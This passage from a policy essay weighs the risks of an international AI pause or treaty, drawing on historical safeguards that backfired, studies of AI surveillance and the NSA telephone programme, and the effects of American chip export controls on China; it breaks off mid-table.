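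Even a successful pause agreement may become harder to keep over time. Gan calculates that after two years of a joint pause, growth in computing power would let a cheating follower catch the leader in 5.7 months instead of 12, even though neither country had visibly advanced. Each side therefore needs more intensive monitoring to detect cheating in time. In the main example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost extends this to about 32 months, well short of the five-year pause in *AI 2040*. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, the agreement cannot begin at the original monitoring cost.

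## Historical attempts to control large risks that caused harm themselves

The models of pauses and races depend on assumptions about how governments and companies behave. History shows what people did when they feared a great danger and tried to control it. Some of their measures caused serious harm, while others are blamed for harm they only failed to prevent.

### The ban on biological weapons

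In November 1969, the United States announced that it would stop developing biological weapons, which can spread disease far beyond their intended targets. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts how American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from the British draft. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

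A few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, including seven or eight plants that could together start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents. There is no confirmed case of the Soviet Union using them in war, but in 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues later traced 66 deaths to the leak.

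The treaty probably did not cause the expansion. The Soviet programme began in 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives six reasons for its growth, most of which would have applied without a treaty. For example, the armed forces wanted any technology that the West might have, and biologists wanted money for genetic engineering. One leading scientist reportedly said that the party leadership would refuse to pay for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon.

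Another of the six reasons was that the programme would probably stay secret. The treaty did not provide for inspections, so the Soviet Union could sign it and continue the programme. Zilinskas notes that the treaty's weaknesses became widely understood only between 1989 and 1992, after the programme had become known. Until then, the treaty may have given other countries a false sense of safety, and he thinks NATO countries were poorly prepared for a biological attack.

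The programme also continued after it was exposed. The director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989. According to Leitenberg, senior American and British officials then pressed the Soviet leadership as many as 15 times to end the programme, without success. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when he wrote in 2014.

The treaty still achieved something, since more than 180 countries have joined and none openly claims a right to biological weapons. Leitenberg also found that almost nothing from the Soviet programme had spread to other countries, although NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports continuing worries about the security of Russia's pathogen collections. In the risk calculation, the treaty was mainly a safeguard that only partly prevented the risk it targeted. The AI treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted includes both provisions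 that the negotiators removed in 1971, but the Soviet case suggests that governments also need a way to act on a violation once they find it.

### American biodefence and the anthrax letters

The United States Army develops vaccines at a research institute in Maryland to protect soldiers and civilians against biological attack. The work requires stocks of dangerous bacteria and people who know how to grow them. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) records that the letters killed five people and sickened 17 others, and that about 10,000 more took antibiotics as a precaution. The spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and one large sorting centre stayed closed for more than three years.

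After a seven-year investigation, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army institute, had acted alone. By 2007 its scientists had traced the spores to a flask that he had created and kept. He had also spent unexplained hours in the laboratory at night before each mailing. The suggested motive was connected to his biodefence work. The vaccine he had worked on for years was failing its potency tests, and managers were considering moving him to a different disease. Within months of the attacks, regulators approved the vaccine even though it did not meet the original standard. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court ever tried the case.

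The scientific evidence was weaker than the Department of Justice suggested. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), requested by the FBI, found that the genetic results were consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask but did not prove it. Some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently. The reviewers also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the attacker needed, and thought preparing the spores might have taken from two or three days to several months. They did not examine the rest of the police evidence and gave no view on Ivins's guilt.

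If the FBI was right about Ivins, a programme meant to prevent biological attacks supplied the attacker, the material and the motive. Biodefence may have supplied the material even if the FBI was wrong about him. The letters contained the Ames strain, which researchers isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and sent to the Army institute. Laboratories around the world later received samples. The Department of Justice knew of no other natural outbreak of the strain, so the spores very probably descended from a laboratory's stock.

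These deaths have to be weighed against what biodefence work made possible, including vaccines, treatments and the expertise that 29 laboratories contributed to the investigation. Nobody knows how many attacks biodefence has deterred. The United States responded after 2001 by greatly expanding biodefence research, which gave more people access to dangerous pathogens.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

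During the Cold War, both superpowers feared a surprise attack that would destroy their missiles on the ground, so they built warning systems to detect a launch in time to respond. These systems produced several false alarms, each of which created a small chance of a nuclear war neither side wanted.

Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how screens at American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979. At least ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. The warning came from software that simulated an attack for a test and had reached the live displays. The National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), notes that the head of NORAD,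 the air defence command, later acknowledged that nobody could exactly reproduce the error.

A different fault caused the alarms of June 1980. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated them and explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that, as a safeguard, NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. On 3 June a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos, which turned the test messages into false warnings of an attack. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific.

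Engineers then changed the software to catch the error if it came back. It came back on 6 June. According to a document released by the National Security Archive, the changed software did not immediately recognise the error, and the crews started their engines again. NORAD later changed the test messages so that they no longer resembled warnings. It also installed a screen that let it see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other command posts.

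On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches. It had misclassified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, did not report the warning as genuine, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Forden suggests that the outcome might have been different if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches.

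Nobody died in these incidents. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States did not come close to starting a war in June 1980, because its officers quickly recognised the data as false. They counted 78 meetings in 1979 to assess possible threats to North America, and none had ever reached the final stage, which brings in the president. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured and, according to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, thinks the same alarms could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

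The absence of nuclear war is, by itself, weak evidence that the danger was low. Forden lists four serious false alarms between 1979 and 1995. Even if each had carried a 50% chance of war, the chance of getting through all four without war would have been 6%. The procedures that officers followed are better evidence that the risk was much lower than 50%, but those procedures also depended on people like Petrov.

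The warning systems caused these dangers, since a country without one cannot receive a false warning from it. But the systems also helped to end them. In Forden's account, reassurance from space-based sensors ended three of the four alarms. Without early warning, governments might have relied on riskier measures. The United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock from 1961 to 1968 so that an attack could not destroy them on the ground (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016). It ended the flights after several accidents, the last of which scattered plutonium across the ice near Thule in Greenland.

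### Why adding safeguards can reduce safety

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. The case for adding guards resembles the case for adding spare parts to a machine so that it keeps working when one fails. If two independent guards would each miss an intruder 25% of the time, both would miss only about 6% of intruders. Sagan gave three reasons why this logic can fail.

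In a shared failure, a single cause defeats several safeguards. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, whose separate hydraulic lines could all fail together. Similarly, an added guard might be working for the attackers and let them past all the others. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards carried out 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

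People may also shirk because each expects someone else to do the work. In August 2007, crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto an American bomber. According to The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, nobody checked the missiles because everyone assumed someone else would. Finally, people may overcompensate by taking more risks because they feel protected. For instance, a power company with many guards might keep more dangerous material on site.

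Whether these effects outweigh the benefit of another guard depends on their size. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows how much the result changes with the assumptions. Suppose that a guard working alone stops an attack 75% of the time. If each of $n$ guards has an effectiveness of $e_n$, and the attack succeeds only when all of them fail, the chance of stopping it is

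$$1-(1-e_n)^n.$$

In Scott Sagan's example of shirking, each new guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead reduces it by a constant proportion.

| Number of guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each new guard cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
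| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In the first column of results, adding a sixth guard makes all the guards ineffective. Bunn found this implausible because many sites employ far more than six. He added that a larger force can require two people to be present for every critical task, and that its guards are less likely to run away because they are more likely to think they can win. No public data showed which curve was right, so he recommended using mock attacks to find out.

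*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a computer simulation to test Scott Sagan's three mechanisms by which adding guards might backfire. Shared failures could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made the problem worse, but overcompensation did not cause a backfire. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but not how often real safeguards backfire.

The way safeguards are combined affects the risk of both false alarms and missed attacks. Suppose each of five independent warning sensors has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given week. If any one of them can trigger a response, the chance of a false response is almost 5%. If two particular sensors must agree, the chance falls to 0.01%, but a real attack that either one misses will go unanswered. The American system compared satellite and radar data to reduce false alarms. This comparison couldn't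 prevent the faulty chip's errors, because the chip altered messages after NORAD had analysed the sensor data. Officers caught the error partly because some command posts also received data directly from the sensors.

AI systems that monitor one another could share a weakness in the same way if they came from the same company or training method.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

A measure can also work as intended and still cause deaths because of what replaces the thing it removes. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government wanted to remove the danger of a similar accident in Germany, so it shut eight of the country's 17 nuclear reactors and set dates for closing the others. The last three closed in April 2023.

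In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, first released as a working paper in 2019, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant records and machine learning to estimate what each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports made up most of the missing electricity. In the working paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the phase-out cost society about $12 billion a year, mostly because of those deaths. In the version published in 2022, they put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

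These estimates come from a model, since individual deaths cannot be traced to the phase-out, and they depend on assumptions about what would have happened without it. Defenders of the phase-out argue that it was part of the same political bargain as Germany's support for wind and solar power. If keeping the reactors would have slowed the growth of renewables, the estimates overstate the harm. Defenders also point out that German coal generation later fell well below its 2011 level, but this does not answer the main criticism, because coal use could have fallen faster with the reactors running.

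The phase-out removed the risk of an accident in those reactors. To offset 1,100 pollution deaths a year, however, it would have to prevent an accident that killed 10,000 people about once every nine years. If pollution killed only 400 people a year, the figure would be once every 25 years. German reactors had run for decades without such an accident. The phase-out therefore probably did more harm than good in its early years, even if the working paper's estimate is much too high.

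### Forced population control in India and China

In the 1960s and 1970s, many experts thought that rapid population growth would lead to mass famine. The historian Matthew Connelly describes in *Fatal Misconception* (2008) how foundations, Western governments and international agencies responded by paying for programmes to reduce births in poor countries. The funders often judged these programmes by how many people they sterilised or fitted with contraceptive devices.

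India went furthest to curb population growth during the Emergency, from 1975 to 1977, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties. The authorities gave officials sterilisation quotas. Officials withheld wages, food rations and licences from people who refused to be sterilised, and in some places the police rounded up men for the operation. Doctors sterilised more than eight million people in the year to March 1977, about three times as many as the year before. An official inquiry later recorded 1,774 deaths connected with the operations. Gandhi lost the election of March 1977, and sterilisations fell below one million the following year.

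China introduced its one-child policy in 1979 and 1980. In 1983 alone, the campaign to enforce it involved more than 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them forced. The policy also made an existing preference for sons more damaging, because some parents aborted or abandoned daughters. By the mid-2000s, about 118 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with a natural ratio of about 105. The Communist Party had suggested in 1980 that a different policy might be possible in 30 years, but it did not allow all couples a second child until 2016.

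With coercive population control, the harm came from the measure itself, which probably achieved much less than its supporters believed. In China, the average number of children per woman fell from almost six in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade, before the one-child policy began. Earlier campaigns, some also coercive, contributed to that fall. The Chinese government credits its policies with preventing 400 million births, but demographers such as Wang Feng and Cai Yong argue that economic development would have prevented many of them anyway. In India, the average has since fallen to about two children per woman without another sterilization campaign on the scale of the one during the Emergency.

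The predicted famines did not happen either, although the world's population has doubled since the mid-1970s. Better crops and farming methods increased the food supply. The programmes' supporters had therefore overestimated both the baseline risk of famine and the benefit of coercion. Connelly's history supports Caplan's warning that people who believe they face a great danger may accept cruelty they would otherwise reject, but it does not show that every such belief is wrong.

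### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol also created a new risk, but did far more good than harm. Chemicals called CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Every government eventually joined the treaty, which phased out CFCs and has ended about 99% of the production and use of all the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers. The United States Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

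After the Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs to protect the ozone layer, manufacturers replaced many of them with HFCs, which do almost no harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases too, so the treaty still slowed global warming overall. But as the use of HFCs grew, their warming effect risked becoming large. In 2016, governments agreed to cut HFCs too, through the Kigali Amendment to the treaty. Scientists estimate that the amendment could avoid up to half a degree Celsius of warming by the end of the century.

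The treaty's design helped governments notice and correct the problem. The treaty requires them to review the controls at least every four years, using reports from panels of scientists and other experts. They can tighten the limits on a chemical already covered without negotiating a new treaty, and they have allowed temporary exemptions for uses such as asthma inhalers. A fund helps poorer countries pay for the change.

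Violations of the CFC ban were also hard to hide. In 2018, scientists reported that air measurements showed unexpected emissions of one CFC. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 the emissions had fallen sharply. The Biological Weapons Convention had no comparable way to detect violations, since bacteria grown in a closed laboratory leave no trace in the atmosphere.

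### What a list of failures can show

These cases prove that safeguards can cause harm in several ways, and that the harm can be large. The population programmes injured tens of millions of people. But writers choose such cases because something went wrong, so the cases cannot show how often safeguards fail. Suppose governments have made 200 attempts to control large risks since 1945. A writer could find five bad failures to describe whether 3% of those attempts had backfired badly (six cases) or half had (100 cases).

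The cases also differ in how strongly they support the charge of backfire:

| Case | Main harm | Did the measure cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | A secret Soviet programme and at least 66 deaths in 1979 | Mostly not, though it may have encouraged false confidence |
| American biodefence | Five deaths in 2001 | Yes, if the FBI was right |
| Nuclear early warning | Several false alarms, no deaths | Yes, but it also helped to end them |
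| German phase-out | Perhaps 1,100 deaths a year | Probably, but the number depends on the comparison |
| Population control | Tens of millions of forced or pressured procedures | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | Some extra warming from HFCs | Yes, but with a large net benefit |

To estimate the failure rate fairly, researchers would need to start with a complete list, such as every arms control treaty signed since 1945, and record each outcome by rules fixed in advance. They would still miss some harm, because some of it stays secret. The public knew nothing of a false alert on 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published the documents in 2012, and the Soviet weapons programme might have stayed hidden for longer without defectors. Successes are also easy to overlook, because nobody can observe a war or epidemic that a safeguard prevented.

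History also gives only limited reassurance about existential risk, because no one would have survived to record a safeguard that destroyed humanity. Conversely, the ordinary failures of past safeguards do not show that similar measures against AI would do permanent harm.

### Features of the worse cases

The clearest difference between the worst cases and the rest is that the worst involved coercing individuals. In India and China, officials forced medical procedures on people, under quotas that rewarded officials for the number performed. The Montreal Protocol regulated companies that made particular chemicals, and most people never had to deal with an inspector. By this standard, an AI treaty that monitors large data centres is safer than one that monitors researchers or home computers.

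Secrecy also caused harm by keeping people from finding out that a safeguard had failed. It hid the Soviet programme for almost two decades, and press censorship during the Emergency made abuses harder to expose. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because biodefence laboratories should not publish instructions for making weapons and AI inspectors should not reveal how to build a dangerous system. Such bodies need outsiders with enough access to check them.

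These policies also did less harm when someone could end them. American commanders could stop flying armed bombers once the accidents showed the danger, and Indian voters could remove a government. China's policy continued for 35 years, long after many of its own demographers had called for change. A suggested end date was not enough, because nobody outside the party could enforce it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has no fixed end date, so its safety would depend heavily on who could force a review.

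In the worse cases, nobody with power was responsible for assessing the risks that the safeguard itself created. Indian officials counted sterilisations rather than the harm they caused, and German ministers closed reactors without first weighing the likely deaths from coal. Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels reported on the substitutes as well as the chemicals they replaced. An AI treaty could create a similar panel, separate from its inspectors, to report regularly on abuses of surveillance and on the benefits lost through restrictions.

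There are too few cases to show that these four features cause the harm. The features also tend to occur together, since a government that forces people to obey usually also restricts what they can say about it. Germany's nuclear phase-out was open and democratic, yet it probably caused many deaths. The Montreal Protocol had an easier task than an AI treaty would, because a few companies made most of the chemicals, affordable substitutes soon became available, and no country could gain military power by cheating.

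## What surveillance systems in operation show

Past safeguards did the most harm where they gave officials power over individuals, and many people fear that monitoring under an AI treaty would do the same. This fear depends on the claims that AI surveillance helps regimes stay in power and that monitoring built for one danger persists and spreads to other uses. Researchers can test both claims because governments already watch their citizens with AI.

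### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most detailed evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. Police and other public security agencies had signed about 28,000 of these contracts with makers of facial recognition software. One contract required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

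When unrest in a prefecture (a large unit of local government) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of this software rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both. To address this, Beraja and colleagues predicted unrest from the weather, which affects whether people gather but has no obvious effect on what software the police buy months later. A statistical procedure chose the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Unrest predicted this way led to even larger purchases.

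Finding out whether the software works is harder, because the police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might suggest that it causes protest. The study therefore measured how much unrest followed when the weather favoured protest, and whether this depended on how much facial recognition the police already had. An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras reduced the effect by at least half, but cameras alone made no difference. Software bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce unrest, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments.

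The estimate of one quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 2% to 54% when all the study's controls are included. Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, so prefectures that invested heavily may differ from others in ways that these checks missed. The study also measures local protest, not the survival of the government, and Beraja and colleagues do not think that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

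People in China still protest about land seizures, unpaid wages and corruption. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* describes how protests against pandemic lockdowns grew for months in 2022 despite heavy censorship and surveillance. They ended in the "white paper" protests, which openly criticised the central leadership. The government dropped most of its pandemic restrictions that December.

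Two other findings in *AI-tocracy* suggest that the effect could grow. Police departments that bought the software hired fewer officers a year later, and more of their recruits worked at desks. These changes slightly reduce a regime's dependence on people who might refuse its orders.

The contracts also improved the technology. Firms that won their first police contract in a place with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, around half of them for commercial customers. They were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms that won other government contracts in similar places. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, because the regime's spending improves AI, which strengthens the regime.

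### Whether surveillance keeps regimes in power

Other governments can buy the same tools. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of these sales and the United States 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, but established democracies were not.

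Of 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 that imported less. If the imports made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The heavy importers were also making their elections less fair, and Chinese arms sales to such governments rose during unrest too. Beraja and colleagues therefore treat the imports as one part of a wider effort to hold on to power, and the effect of the AI cannot be separated from the rest.

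Governments that buy surveillance technology differ from those that do not, which makes it hard to isolate the technology's effects. In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter (2025) tried to correct for this in a study of 153 projects by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in 64 countries. They used data from countries without Huawei technology to estimate what would have happened in each recipient country without it. In autocracies, the technology led to more digital surveillance, internet filtering and shutdowns, and more repression of people for what they posted online. It had none of these effects in democracies, which Carter and Carter attribute partly to courts, legislatures and independent media.

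*Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that researchers have substantially overstated China's export of digital repression. *Digital Authoritarianism* (Lucaccini, 2025) finds that democracies generally refrain from digital repression, but that those with illiberal leaders behave much as autocracies do.

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) tested whether digital repression helps dictatorships last longer, using expert ratings of how much they had censored, monitored and shut down the internet and social media since 2000. More digital repression made protest less likely. That should help dictators, because protests brought down 23% of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, compared with about 9% for coups. Dictatorships that used more digital repression lasted longer, but the difference was small and statistically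 insignificant. The data covered less than two decades, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

Even clear evidence that surveillance helps regimes survive for two decades would be little evidence that it could keep them in power for centuries. Suppose a regime has a 2% chance of falling each year and surveillance halves it. The regime's chance of lasting 20 years rises from 67% to 82%, but its chance of lasting 500 years is still below 1%. To give it a 50% chance of lasting 500 years, surveillance would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.14%. No study of existing surveillance has found an effect close to that size.

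Opponents of all these regimes can also organise from exile, and other governments can pressure the regimes or stop supporting them. East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens, by an estimate that Frantz and colleagues cite, but its government fell within months in 1989 after Hungary opened its border and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. Surveillance may therefore be more effective under a world government than these regimes' records suggest, because, as 80,000 Hours points out, a world government would face no outside pressure.

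### The American telephone-records programme

In the United States, a well-documented monitoring programme outlived its justification. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. At first the programme relied on the president's authority alone, and from 2006 a secret court approved it under the Patriot Act.

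The NSA kept the records for five years. Analysts could start a search only from a number that they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, but they could then follow its contacts for three steps. If each number had contact with 100 others, one search could reach a million numbers. In 2009 the government admitted to the court that the NSA had broken the rules by checking new records every day against a list of almost 18,000 numbers, of which only about 2,000 had met the required standard. The court tightened its supervision but let the programme continue.

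The government publicly confirmed the programme only in June 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden leaked a court order. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, reported that it could not find a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In one case the records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, who had sent money to a Somali militant group but was not planning an attack. The board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. A majority of the board considered the programme illegal and recommended ending it.

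Congress banned the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records in June 2015, and the program ended that November. Under the new system, telephone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to particular suspects. The agency still received more than 500 million records in 2017. In 2019 it gave up this system too, after repeatedly receiving records it had no right to collect.

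The programme therefore lasted about 14 years without clear evidence that it worked, but ordinary politics ended it. An expiry date helped but was not enough by itself. Congress had renewed the relevant part of the Patriot Act several times while the public knew little or nothing about the programme. The June 2015 deadline had a different result because by then the public knew about it, an independent body had assessed it and a federal appeals court had ruled against it. An expiry date in an AI treaty would likewise offer little protection if the people voting on renewal did not know what the inspectors were doing.

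### How monitoring spreads to new uses

A more recent American case shows how easily AI monitoring can spread to new purposes. Flock Safety sells cameras that use AI to read number plates and recognise vehicles, and many towns bought them to find stolen cars and solve local crimes. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media published an analysis of the network's search records, which found more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal authorities or that appeared to concern immigration. The police could make these searches using the existing cameras and data.

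The spread became public because officers had to enter a reason for each search and a journalist could obtain the records. Officials in Illinois, where state law prohibits using plate data for immigration enforcement, opened an investigation. Flock paused its trial programmes with federal agencies, and some towns cancelled their contracts.

In Russia, by contrast, a court ruling had no practical effect. Moscow police used facial recognition to find Nikolai Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro in 2019 with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that this violated his rights, but by then Russia had left the convention that the court enforces.

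### Monitoring people and monitoring hardware

These systems spread easily to new uses because they identify people. A camera network built to find terrorists can also find protesters once someone changes the watch list. A sensor that measures how hard a group of AI chips is working cannot identify anyone. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would mainly learn where large numbers of chips are and whether anyone is using them to train a forbidden model. The finding that facial recognition weakens protest therefore does not apply to the treaty's monitoring of chips.

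The treaty would also do little about existing surveillance. Facial recognition needs far less computing power than the most capable AI systems, so police forces could keep using it under the proposed limits. The danger from these tools therefore belongs mostly in the baseline of the risk calculation, not in the new risk $q$.

Hardware inspections can still spread to other uses. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for forbidden weapons and installed cameras at suspect sites. The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that American intelligence had hidden equipment in this monitoring system and used it to listen to Iraqi military communications without the UN agency's knowledge. The spying did not help anyone control the Iraqi population, but it damaged trust in the inspections, and the United Nations replaced the agency later that year. Similar misuse of an AI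 treaty's inspections is more likely to reduce $d$, the chance that the agreement holds, than to produce a tyranny.

The evidence about monitoring people applies more directly to the treaty's ban on dangerous research, because an agency looking for secret projects would have reason to track researchers' contacts too. If it watched 50,000 researchers and each had 100 contacts, tracking their direct contacts would add as many as five million people. The data would show who knew whom, which is useful for breaking up a political movement as well as a secret laboratory. The same evidence would apply to home computers if the treaty's limits fell low enough to cover them.

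The NSA kept its telephone programme running for years without showing that it worked, and an agency that inspects AI chips might also outlast the danger it was meant to control. The agency's usefulness would be even harder to judge, because an absence of secret AI projects could mean either that the inspections deterred them or that nobody had tried.

The American programme ended because people outside the agency could examine it and force a change. The draft treaty's two leading members are the United States, where courts, journalists and legislators could investigate abuses, and China, where they have much less freedom to do so. The results from Huawei's projects suggest that the same monitoring powers could be fairly safe in the United States and help to repress people in China.

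## What AI restrictions in force have done to where and how AI is developed

Critics of AI restrictions argue that the work would move beyond inspectors' reach, to other countries, companies, armed forces or secret projects, and that the people who took it over would be less careful. Muhammad Amir writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* that after the United States restricted chip sales to China, "capability migrated rather than disappeared". No government has yet tried a general pause, but several have imposed narrower restrictions, which give some idea of how much work moves and where it goes.

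### American controls on chips for China

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The department tightened the rules in 2023, but in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, an improved version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers.

For most of this time, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not import. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, compared with 16 in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Exporters also need a licence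 to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

### Where the computing power came from instead

Of China's sources of AI chips, smuggling is the hardest to measure. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

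Weak enforcement was part of the problem. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. According to reports Rhodium cites, the Commerce Department delayed sanctions for months. It restricted sales to Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms only in November 2026, after the case had become a scandal.

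Renting foreign computing power probably mattered more than smuggling chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, estimates that Chinese companies are renting the equivalent of a million H100s abroad in 2026. Its forecast, made before the November rule, was 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

Chinese factories supply less computing power. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026. Its best chip has about half the power of an H100, so that is at most about 750,000 H100-equivalents. The largest known shift in AI development was therefore to data centres in third countries. These still depend on American chips, so changes in American rules can affect them.

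Amir's main example of displacement is a 7-nanometre chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made for a Huawei phone in 2023, but the analysis firm TechInsights had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in July 2022, three months before the main controls began. Making some advanced chips is also much easier than making enough of them. Somala and Bye calculate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and expect it to stay around four years behind until 2030. The controls deny China the machines that make the densest chips, and China probably won't have its own versions ready before 2030.

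Satellite images show the result of these restrictions. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses them to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one.

### Whether controls speed up China's own chip industry

Nvidia and other opponents of the controls argue that the controls push China to become self-reliant sooner. Rhodium's projections for 2030 help show how strong this effect would have to be. They give US computing power as a multiple of Chinese companies' computing power, including what those companies rent abroad.

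| American policy | China struggles to expand chip production | China succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies may rent chips through American cloud providers | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict limits on renting, smuggling and H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls produce a larger gap in both columns. They would gain nothing by 2030 only if they were the reason for China's success, so that the real choice was between the top left and bottom right figures. Even then, the gap in 2027 would be 12 times under strict controls, compared with 7 times under the looser policy. Rhodium expects that fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence in the White House will keep the government from committing fully to either policy.

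### Why the gap between models is much smaller

The difference in computing power has not produced an equally large difference in AI capability. Most comparisons look at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the best of these are Chinese. The estimates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

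| Estimate | Abilities tested | Period | Lag behind the best closed models |
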